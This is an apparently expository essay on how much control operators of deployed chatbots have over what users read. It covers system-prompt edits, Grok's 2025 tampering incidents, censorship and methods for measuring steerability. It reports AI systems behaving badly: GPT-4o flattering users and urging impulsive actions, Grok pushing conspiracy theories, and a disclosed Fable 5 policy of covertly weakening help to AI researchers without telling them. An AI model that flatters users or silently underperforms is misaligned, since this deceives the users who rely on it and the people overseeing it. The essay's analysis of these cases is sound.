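# How much influence a deployed language model gives its operators, and how to measure it

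## Operators, users and what counts as influence

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to what people type. Companies use these models in chatbots, search engines and office software, and a single model may serve hundreds of millions of people. Whoever runs the model decides which subjects it will discuss, in what tone and for which customers, and can change those decisions at any time. An operator is anyone in that position, whether the company that made the model, a business that builds on it, an employee with the right access, or a state that can compel any of them. Operator influence is how much operators' choices change what other people read, believe and do.

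An early case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then serving ChatGPT's users, which began rolling out on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, staff responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message and that users usually never see. On Monday they started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of leaked copies of the prompt. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. OpenAI has not published how many answers the Sunday edit altered, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy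 in GPT‑4o*, so the number presumably ran into the millions by morning.

The edit was a repair, and few users would object to it. The same access would have served for any other instruction.

### Who can overrule whom

The provider trains and serves the model. A deployer is a business that builds a product on a provider's model, such as an airline with an automated help desk. Users type questions to the model. Third parties don't use the model but are affected by its output, such as a job applicant whose letter it ranks.

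OpenAI has written down an order of precedence for the first three. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models ought to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level beats a lower one. In the October 2025 edition OpenAI (2025) set out five levels. (Its word for a deployer is "developer".)

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, by any message |
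| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a message to the model | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, over some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| User | The user, over some defaults from OpenAI | The deployer or OpenAI |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Anyone, even by implication |

Root rules bind every message, but they do not bind OpenAI, which edits the document. OpenAI reissued the Spec on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The Spec is also a target, and OpenAI concedes that its working models do not yet fully match it.

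Users may not know that system or developer messages exist, and deployers may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain. Third parties have no level of authority, so they are protected only by what the higher levels forbid. OpenAI also doesn't require deployers to follow all the principles it accepts for its own products. It gives them wide latitude on the theory that a deployer who restricts users too much will lose them to competitors. This theory holds only if users can notice the restrictions and have alternatives.

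The table also leaves out people who act through a provider but are not providers themselves. A government can order a provider to change a system-level rule, and an insider may be able to change one without an order. According to an xAI executive cited in The Decoder's *Grok 3 rebels against Musk* (2025), one employee altered the instructions of the company's Grok chatbot in February 2025 so that it ignored sources naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation.

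### Influence compared with what?

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will even against resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt this to AI by defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even if others resist. In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a version that is easier to measure, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do.

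Dahl's last few words carry a comparison. Let x be something a user might do, s the operator's setting and b some baseline. Then

influence = P(user does x, given s) − P(user does x, given b)

Suppose 40 of every 100 users sign a petition after reading the answer as the operator set it, and 35 would have signed after reading the baseline answer. The operator's influence is 5 percentage points. Anyone with access to the users can count the 40, but the researcher has to estimate the 35 because it depends on what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently.

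CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton team's audit of how ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations affects its answers. The audit covered 160 users in five states with close Senate races, in the last days before the 2026 midterms. The team put each question to ChatGPT four times through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies scored each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, so the team used the difference between the two memory-off answers to estimate how much variation was due to chance. Memory-on and memory-off answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than the two memory-off answers did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers 0.10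 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Both effects are small, and the figures are preliminary. Two days before the audit began, OpenAI had adopted much the same comparison as a standard. It wrote in its October 2026 Spec, as quoted in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation.

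However, OpenAI's choice of source affects ChatGPT's answers whether memory is on or off, so comparing the two sets of answers cannot isolate the effect of that choice. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's replies to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that none did when the team repeated the audit a week after polling day, perhaps partly because the questions were now in the past tense.

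The same problem affects the default model more generally, meaning the model as it answers before a deployer or user adjusts it. It is the easiest baseline to use, and a good one for judging deployers, since an auditor can compare answers with and without the airline's system prompt. But an auditor cannot use it to detect what the provider has done, and it changes over time. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, dated 29 October 2026 gave answers averaging 2,970 characters on a set of health questions, down from 3,361 for the version of three weeks earlier. Two auditors working a week apart could have measured against different defaults without knowing it.

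A rival company's model is outside the provider's control but may lean the same way. Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) reports on a test in which the Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that Meta set up, put seven politically critical requests to ten commercial models, including models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. In aggregate, the models criticised the authorities in Chile, Japan or Britain much more readily than those in Cambodia, China or Saudi Arabia, even when the user was in Australia. Comparing models that share this lean with each other would reveal little of it.

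Influence can also be measured against what the person would have read if they had used no model at all, perhaps a search page or a newspaper, each with its own editors or ranking rules. That alternative differs from user to user, and it is getting harder to observe because 65% of Americans report seeing AI summaries in search engines at least sometimes.

The remaining option is an ideal, the balanced answer. In an example from the October 2026 Spec, a self-described Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling and should get both the supporters' case and the critics' case. This works tolerably where a dispute has two recognised sides, but someone still has to choose the sides. Giving equal space to both camps on whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election would itself be a slant.

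So no baseline is neutral, and a figure for influence means little until its author states the baseline. The choice should depend on the decision being examined. The provider's default is a suitable baseline for measuring the effect of a deployer's prompt, and the previous day's version is suitable for an overnight change. For the combined effect of everything a provider has done, the only baselines left are a rival model, no model and an ideal, and it is safer to report results against more than one.

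### Power held, power used and effects nobody wanted

An operator can hold power without using it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it leaves this power unused but still holds it, because its staff could still write such a message. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* reports that OpenAI deleted a help-page assurance that its partnerships do not influence ChatGPT's shopping results. The deletion leaves more room for influence but is not evidence that any took place. A researcher therefore has to measure power held, which is how far the operator could push the answers if it tried, separately from power used, which is how far it has pushed them.

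Weber's definition of power depends on an actor's will, which makes the April 2025 update an awkward case. OpenAI did not intend to make the model flattering. It believes that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. The update still changed what people read. It therefore seems cleaner to use "power" for what an operator could bring about on purpose, and "influence" for any change its choices cause, intended or not. One update often has both intended and unintended effects. OpenAI meant GPT-6 Luna's October revision to be briefer and less flattering, and it was briefer, but it also made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. In the Oversight Board's study, the intention is unknown because the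 board could not determine whether the refusals came from biases in the training data or from companies weighing their legal risks. Either way, a protester in Brisbane who wants a leaflet about Saudi Arabia is worse off, and so are the people who would have read it.

### Decisions, agendas and preferences

Dahl looked for power in open decisions, where one can see who gets their way. Later theorists argued that this approach misses most power. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed to the power to keep a matter from coming up for decision, and Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, so that no conflict arises. All three of these "faces" of power have counterparts in a chatbot.

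A chatbot influences a decision when it names a candidate to a voter who asks whom to support. In the Princeton audits, chatbots did this in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards, when an answer could no longer affect a vote.

The chatbot that the US government launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026 may show an operator influencing the agenda. That day, it told people who asked about fraud in the 2020 election that official assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later, it replied that it does not provide political commentary. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* collected more such pairs. For example, the chatbot first answered a question about the president's budget law with an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance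 by 2034, and later refused to answer. The magazine infers that officials altered the settings, but the agency report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, calls this unclear. The two accounts also disagree about inflation, since the second found that the chatbot still contradicted the president on that subject. With only a handful of queries on each side, wording and chance could explain some of the differences. If officials did make the change, they stopped the chatbot from discussing the subject without disputing any facts.

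Preferences are the hardest of these to study, as the flattering GPT-4o update shows. A person who hears for weeks that every grievance is justified may come to want different things. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users approved. Approval is poor evidence when the product may be changing the standards people judge it by. There is no good public measurement of how much the April update changed what people wanted, and there may never be one, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

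### Which kind of concentration?

How much this influence matters depends on how concentrated control of the models is. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three meanings of the word that people conflate. Development is concentrated when a few organisations make the leading models. Service is concentrated when a few companies host them, which can be avoided even if development is concentrated, since a developer can license its model to many hosts. Control concerns who directs the models' work, and according to the essay it is fairly diffuse at present, because very many users decide what tasks to set.

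A commenter objected that the three form a chain of dependence, so whoever dominates development or service can cut everyone else off. The author replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but doesn't because it depends on its customers' fees. He argued that contracts and law could protect the users of AI in the same way. He added that if a provider turned out to be able to take over without losing its customers, people would have been mistaken about who held control.

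The reply has force against open seizure but is much weaker against quiet changes, because customers do not leave over what they cannot see. The comparison with servers is also imperfect, because someone who rents a server chooses the software on it, while a ChatGPT user chooses the task and OpenAI has already shaped how the model will carry it out. Hundreds of millions of people can choose the tasks while one company controls how the model does them, and OpenAI used that control that Sunday night.

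At the far end of the scale, Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration. It has three parts, and a scenario must have them all:

- **Acquisition:** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain sufficient power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
- **Disempowerment:** the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
- **Entrenchment:** the result becomes part of the structure of society, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

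The GPT-4o episode falls far short of this definition. It reached many people, but it disempowered no majority, and OpenAI reversed it within a week under pressure from users. Most of the influence that researchers can now measure is also far below the threshold. The definition gives no number for "severely" or "sufficient", so it is more useful for sorting scenarios than for ranking companies. It does show why the size of an effect is not enough to judge it by, since a modest slant that nobody can undo may matter more than a large one that lasts a few days.

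Four links connect an operator's decision to an outcome of that kind: control, reach, effect and dependence. Control is how far the operator can change a model's outputs. Reach is the share of a population that receives them. Effect is what the changed outputs do to opinions, votes and actions. Dependence is what people and institutions would lose if the operator withdrew the service. A break early in the chain prevents influence further along. For example, an operator that can rewrite every answer of a model nobody uses has control but no influence. Dependence also affects the earlier links, because the more users would lose by leaving, the less an operator has to fear from those who notice a change and dislike it.

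## How an operator changes what a model says

An operator can intervene at several points between the text a model learns from and the answer a user reads. Changing the training text takes months and alters what the model knows, while changing the system prompt takes minutes and doesn't alter the model.

### Training text

A model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text that the provider chooses. Providers routinely remove duplicates, personal data and adult sites with simple rules, such as a list of banned words, or with a trained program that sorts pages. An operator who wanted to suppress a subject could use the same tools. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, examine how operators could misuse alignment methods, the techniques that make a model behave as its maker intends. They rate filtering the training text as the most expensive and deepest form of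 control. A word list can remove a named event fairly easily, but removing a whole viewpoint takes a sorting program and more skill. Afterwards, the model cannot produce the missing information unless later training or the conversation supplies it.

An operator can aim this method at a topic or a language but not at particular users, because every user of the model gets the same gap. Its effects are also slow to correct. In July 2025 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes the post, in which he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and hoped the next model would be better.

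Outsiders can see very little of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training text as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Readers can't tell from that description what Anthropic left out of the mix.

### Post-training and written rules

In the most common kind of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the model towards answers that this program scores highly. The operator can change the result by choosing different raters or briefing them differently. Providers also use written rules to train models. Anthropic has models criticise and revise their own answers against a list of principles it calls a constitution, and OpenAI teaches models to reason through its policies before they answer. Ball and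 Hackemann note that rules are easier to change than ratings, because nobody has to collect new comparisons.

A new rule still has to be trained into the model, which usually takes days or weeks. Musk promised in February 2026 that Grok 4.2 would improve every week, with published release notes, according to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026). He also advertised the model's political lean by posting a comparison in which only Grok answered "No" when asked whether the United States was built on stolen land. His posts don't show whether that answer came from post-training or a prompt.

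Post-training can target a topic or a language. It can also teach a model to behave differently for particular people, which is how a hidden loyalty could arise. The known side effect of post-training is less variety in the model's answers. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, cite evidence that training on ratings narrows a model's answers towards the preferences of the group that gave the ratings. The changes from post-training persist between conversations but are fairly shallow, and users can sometimes get around them with carefully worded requests (jailbreaks).

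### System prompts

The system prompt is the cheapest of these tools, since a new prompt costs almost nothing. It takes effect with the next message, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to ChatGPT showed. A prompt can also target a single question. Futurism's *Get Grokked* reports that after Grok told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI wrote an instruction for that one question, telling the model to answer that an AI may not make such a choice. A deployer's prompt reaches only the users of its own product, and an operator can aim it at one person by adding personal details.

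Anthropic also used the system prompt to address a more serious problem. It found in testing that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and left retraining to future releases. Deployers who write their own prompts presumably don't get the fix.

A system prompt does not reliably control what a model says. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). An instruction about one subject can therefore change answers about others. Users can see the prompt only if the operator publishes it or someone leaks it.

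### Retrieved sources

Many chatbots search the web and add the pages they find to the text the model reads before answering. An operator can block a site, favour a partner's site or tell the model which kinds of source to ignore, and the change takes effect as fast as a prompt edit. The answer still looks well sourced, and users can check the pages it cites, but they have no list of the pages that were left out.

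A model can also favor certain sources without any instruction that outsiders know of. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that Grok 4's written reasoning showed it looking up Musk's posts when users asked about the Middle East, immigration or abortion. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself, which suggests that a line in the prompt was not enough to fix it.

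### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program, often called a classifier, that checks a request or an answer and blocks it if it contains prohibited content. It can be as simple as a list of keywords. A good classifier takes data and expertise to build but costs little to run, and the operator can switch it on for a single topic or country. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, so the model still had the knowledge that the refusal hid.

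Filters also block harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test on graduate-level science questions in which Fable 5 scored 93.18%. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%.

### Routing

Routing means choosing which model, or which version of it, answers a given request. An operator needs a second model to do this, but once it has one, it can switch a single user instantly. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a Fable 5 request as cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic routes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The second model may come from another company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that Musk announced that xAI's Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5. xAI would then choose when some Grok Bot users get answers shaped by Anthropic.

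When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened help to people building frontier language models, without telling them. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original wording, which named three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, and applying a small patch of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

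Researchers found the passage within hours and protested. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it sooner with few false alarms (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

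*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* grants part of this, since automated jailbreaks need a clear signal of success or failure. But it objects that users cannot report a false alarm they never see, and that a provider could widen a silent limit without anyone outside noticing. Critics learned of the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it. After the reversal, a commenter on the essay wrote that he was switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a preprint, and that the work was good enough that he would not have known without the notice.

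The table compares the six means. The cost ratings draw on Ball and Hackemann, and the times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Means | Time to take effect | Cost | Narrowest aim | Main side effect | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Months | Very high | A topic or language | Gaps for every user | Staff who handle the data |
| Post-training and written rules | Days to weeks | Moderate to high | A topic or group of users | Less varied answers | Staff; the public sees any published rules |
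| System prompt | Minutes | Negligible | One question or one user | Changes to unrelated answers | Staff; the public if published or leaked |
| Retrieved sources | Minutes to hours | Low | One topic or website | Missing evidence | Users see cited sources, not excluded ones |
| Output filters | Minutes once built | Low to run, moderate to build | One phrase, topic or country | Blocked harmless requests | Users, if the refusal is open |
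| Routing | Minutes once a second model exists | Low, apart from the second model | One user | Uneven quality | Users, if the operator tells them |

### Grok in 2025

Three changes to Grok in 2025 show how these tools work in practice. In February, Grok's search instructions included a line to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The line therefore removed evidence rather than telling Grok what to conclude. Users on X found it because xAI left its prompts open to view. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin also said that Musk was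 not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The change was brief, but its exact duration is unclear.

The reversal may not have restored the earlier answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) says this suggests xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training. That is plausible but unproven, since a model's answers can also change for unrelated reasons.

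At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, whatever they had asked, including one person who wanted a baseball player's statistics. This lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI called the change unauthorised but did not identify the employee responsible, according to WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*.

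The next day Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general, but xAI did not clarify whether the two were connected. The May change was easy to catch because it also affected answers to questions that weren't about South Africa. Otherwise it might have lasted much longer.

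The July case had more than one possible cause. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to its public instructions telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update reactivated a set of old instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI blamed the code and did not name anyone responsible.

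To find the cause, the company's engineers ran tests with parts of the instructions removed. They blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces: not to fear offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In hateful threads, Grok followed these instructions by writing hateful replies. A reviewer who read the second or third instruction on its own might have thought it harmless, so the fault would have been hard to find without running the model.

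xAI had promised after the May incident to publish its prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. If its July account is right, publication was not enough, because the harmful lines came in through software that assembled the final instructions. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it is the whole text that the model receives.

### Who inside the company can make the change

Later stages of the process are easier to access. Altering the training text requires access to the data pipeline and an enormous amount of computing, so many colleagues will know about the work. Post-training requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a smaller but still noticeable amount of computing. Changing prompts, search settings, filters or routing requires only access to the running service, and the xAI employee evidently had that access in February 2025.

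Requiring a second signature changes the odds considerably. Suppose n employees can each edit a prompt alone, and each has a probability p of making an improper edit in a given year. The chance of at least one such edit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 50 employees has a 0.1% probability of being willing to make an improper edit, the chance that at least one is willing is about 4.9%. If every edit needs two employees to sign, the chance that the company has at least two willing people is about 0.12%. These figures are invented and assume that employees act independently, which would not hold if a manager could order both to sign. A second reader also helps catch honest mistakes. A colleague might have told the employee in February that the edit would look like censorship.

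The requirement only works if the software enforces it. In May, xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that the process "was circumvented". xAI promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team. Seven weeks later the old instructions came back through different code, so sign-off has to cover everything that feeds into the prompt.

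Internal signatures also don't protect against decisions made by the company itself. Anthropic described the hidden limits on Fable 5 in its own system card, so they were company policy rather than the work of a rogue employee. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* complains that a small group had decided overnight which uses of the technology were permissible. More signatures from inside the company would not have addressed that complaint, and they would not stop a government that can compel everyone who signs.

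### Censorship by the state

China has gone furthest in compelling operators to change what their models say. In August 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules that require generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid output that threatens national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Ball and Hackemann draw on press reports and earlier research to describe how companies comply at several stages. Engineers filter "problematic" material out of the training text and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly makes providers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are safe, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Filters on the finished answer catch some of what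 the earlier stages miss.

The Chinese state in effect tests the models and leaves the engineering to the companies, which also bear much of the cost. Chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and promote the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. Users who have never heard of the massacre may never ask about it, and so may not encounter the refusal that an informed user would notice.

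Western models also show signs of censorship when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the text available for training in that script has already passed through the Chinese state's controls. This can happen without any Western operator choosing it, and it may explain part of the pattern that the Oversight Board found. Ball and Hackemann add that a provider wanting access to several markets might apply the strictest country's rules everywhere to save the expense of separate versions, but they do not show that any provider has done so.

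Other governments apply pressure too. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention or state-aligned models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, and of the Trump administration pressing American companies to remove instructions about diversity. Courts and constitutional protection for speech limit what a democratic government can order, but in the United States that protection may also cover a company that slants its own model.

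### Does alignment research help censors?

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. A method that trains a model to refuse to give bomb-making instructions works just as well for training it to refuse questions about a massacre, because the technique doesn't depend on whose values it enforces. A more accurate classifier also blocks forbidden political topics with fewer conspicuous mistakes, and a defence against jailbreaks removes a way around the censorship that dissidents might have used. The Grok episodes support this point indirectly, since outsiders caught the changes partly because the control was crude, and better methods would make such changes harder to notice.

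One possible response is to stop the research and keep jailbreaks available as a safeguard for freedom, much as people under repressive governments use private networks to get around internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann reject this because unaligned models have already contributed to deaths and could help criminals. A government can censor without alignment methods by banning foreign models, as China has done. But these methods are probably worth more to it than a ban, because they let it offer its citizens a useful model that avoids the forbidden subjects.

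Peter and Devlin accept much of this diagnosis, since they too think alignment concentrates control over knowledge in a few institutions. They propose letting other people set the alignment targets. They want developers to state whom a model is aligned with and for what use, to preserve disagreements between groups, and to give the people affected a say. The same training methods could then enforce limits that users had chosen. A chatbot that gives voting advice would need different limits from a video game character.

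Several projects have tried to consult the public. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for a version of Anthropic's constitution. Another is asking around 15,000 people in five countries for their views on ten uses of AI. Peter and Devlin classify these efforts as consultation, because the participants could not decide how the final model would behave. Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models, although it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own.

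These methods can serve the public, but whoever controls the weights and the running service decides whether they do. If anyone can download a model's weights, some of that control shifts to groups with enough skill and computing power to retrain it. They can train the model to follow their own rules and remove many of the refusals added in post-training. Restoring facts that the provider kept out of the training text is harder.

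## Measuring how far an operator can move the outputs

Two models can lean the same way and give their operators very different amounts of control. Slant is a consistent lean of a model's answers towards one side of a disputed question. Steerability is how far an operator can move the answers from their default by changing the model's settings or training. Suppose graders score answers from −3 (left) to +3 (right). One model averages −1 and stays between −1.2 and −0.8 whatever its system prompt contains. Another averages 0 by default but moves to −2.5 or +2.5 when instructed. An audit of default answers would flag the first model and pass the second, although the second gives its operator far more control.

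Measuring steerability takes an experiment with at least two settings. Most published audits measure slant instead, because anyone can ask a chatbot questions and score the replies.

### Same questions, different settings

The researcher chooses settings to compare, such as two system prompts, or the same model before and after a round of post-training. The researcher then asks the same fixed list of questions under each setting, collects many answers, and gives them to graders who don't know which setting produced which answer.

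Each setting is tested repeatedly because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory, answers about local election news with and without memory differed by at least one point on a seven-point scale 38% of the time, according to CITP Blog. But two answers under the same setting differed by that much 24% of the time. A study with one answer per setting would have attributed a lot of chance variation to memory.

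Small shifts need large samples. If d is the shift in standard deviations and the answers are independent, the number of answers a researcher needs per setting is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 16 answers per setting, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 1,570. Comparing answers question by question brings the number down, but an auditor with a few dozen screenshots can only detect crude changes.

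The researcher also has to keep everything else constant. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) opened a new chat for every question and switched off memory and, where possible, web search. They sent each question to all the systems within seconds, so that an unannounced update was unlikely to happen between two answers.

Grading is harder to get right. AI judges are cheap, but they have political biases too. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised "Far Left" content 19.2% of the time but "Far Right" content only 2.0%. A judge that scores every answer half a point too far left will get a model's slant wrong, but the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one setting's average from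 another's. Subtraction doesn't remove errors caused by uneven sensitivity. For example, a judge that mostly fails to recognise far-right content will still understate how far an operator has pushed a model in that direction.

### Measuring the shift

The simplest measure is the difference between the average slant under one setting and the average under another. Researchers usually divide it by the standard deviation so that they can compare studies with different scales. But an average can hide shifts in opposite directions. In the Princeton data, memory moved Democrats' answers 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democratic side and Republicans' answers 0.08 towards the Republican side. The average shift across equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would be close to zero, so the team measured movement towards each user's own party. Even by that measure, answers still moved both ways.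 With memory on, 19% of answers were at least a point closer to the user's party and 14% were at least a point further away.

A researcher can also compare the whole spread of answers. If p(y) and q(y) are the shares of answers with score y under two settings, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions of scores to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If every answer scores 0 under one setting, while under another half score −2 and half score +2, the averages are equal but the distance is 1. Someone who sees one score and guesses which of two equally likely settings produced it can be right at most ½ + ½TV of the time.

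Comparing the words themselves is easier but much less informative. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to eight questions for a Republican persona, a Democratic persona and a neutral user. It used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The Republican and Democratic answers had an average similarity of 0.24 when ChatGPT drew the persona from memory. But two sets of answers for the same Republican persona, one using memory and the other custom instructions, scored 0.23. So the measure couldn't separate political differences from rewording.

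An operator who moves one topic may also move others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat each text as a point in a space whose axes are properties of the text, scaled from 0 to 1. Let z₀ be the starting point, z* the requested point and ẑ the point the model reaches. Then

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

The steering error has two components. Miscalibration is the part along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the part at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change, and measures side effects. Suppose an operator wants answers on immigration to move from 0.4 to 0.7 and answers on tax to stay at 0.5, but the model ends up at 0.6 and 0.7. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), about 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, about 0.33. Orthogonality is 0.2/√(0.2² +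 0.2²), about 0.71, because the answers on tax moved as much as those on immigration.

Chang and colleagues applied this to rewriting text, with axes for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guessing, and a median orthogonality of 0.718. More careful prompts did not help. Generating many versions and keeping the best one did help, but took more computation. In a simpler test with two axes, further training of a smaller model did about as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, though side effects remained.

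These models date from 2025 or earlier and the axes concern style, so the numbers do not carry over to politics. The ranking of methods probably matters more here. A deployer who can only write prompts has imprecise control over the outputs, and anyone who can train the model has better control. Altered prompts have had political side effects too, as in May 2025, when one led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in an answer about baseball.

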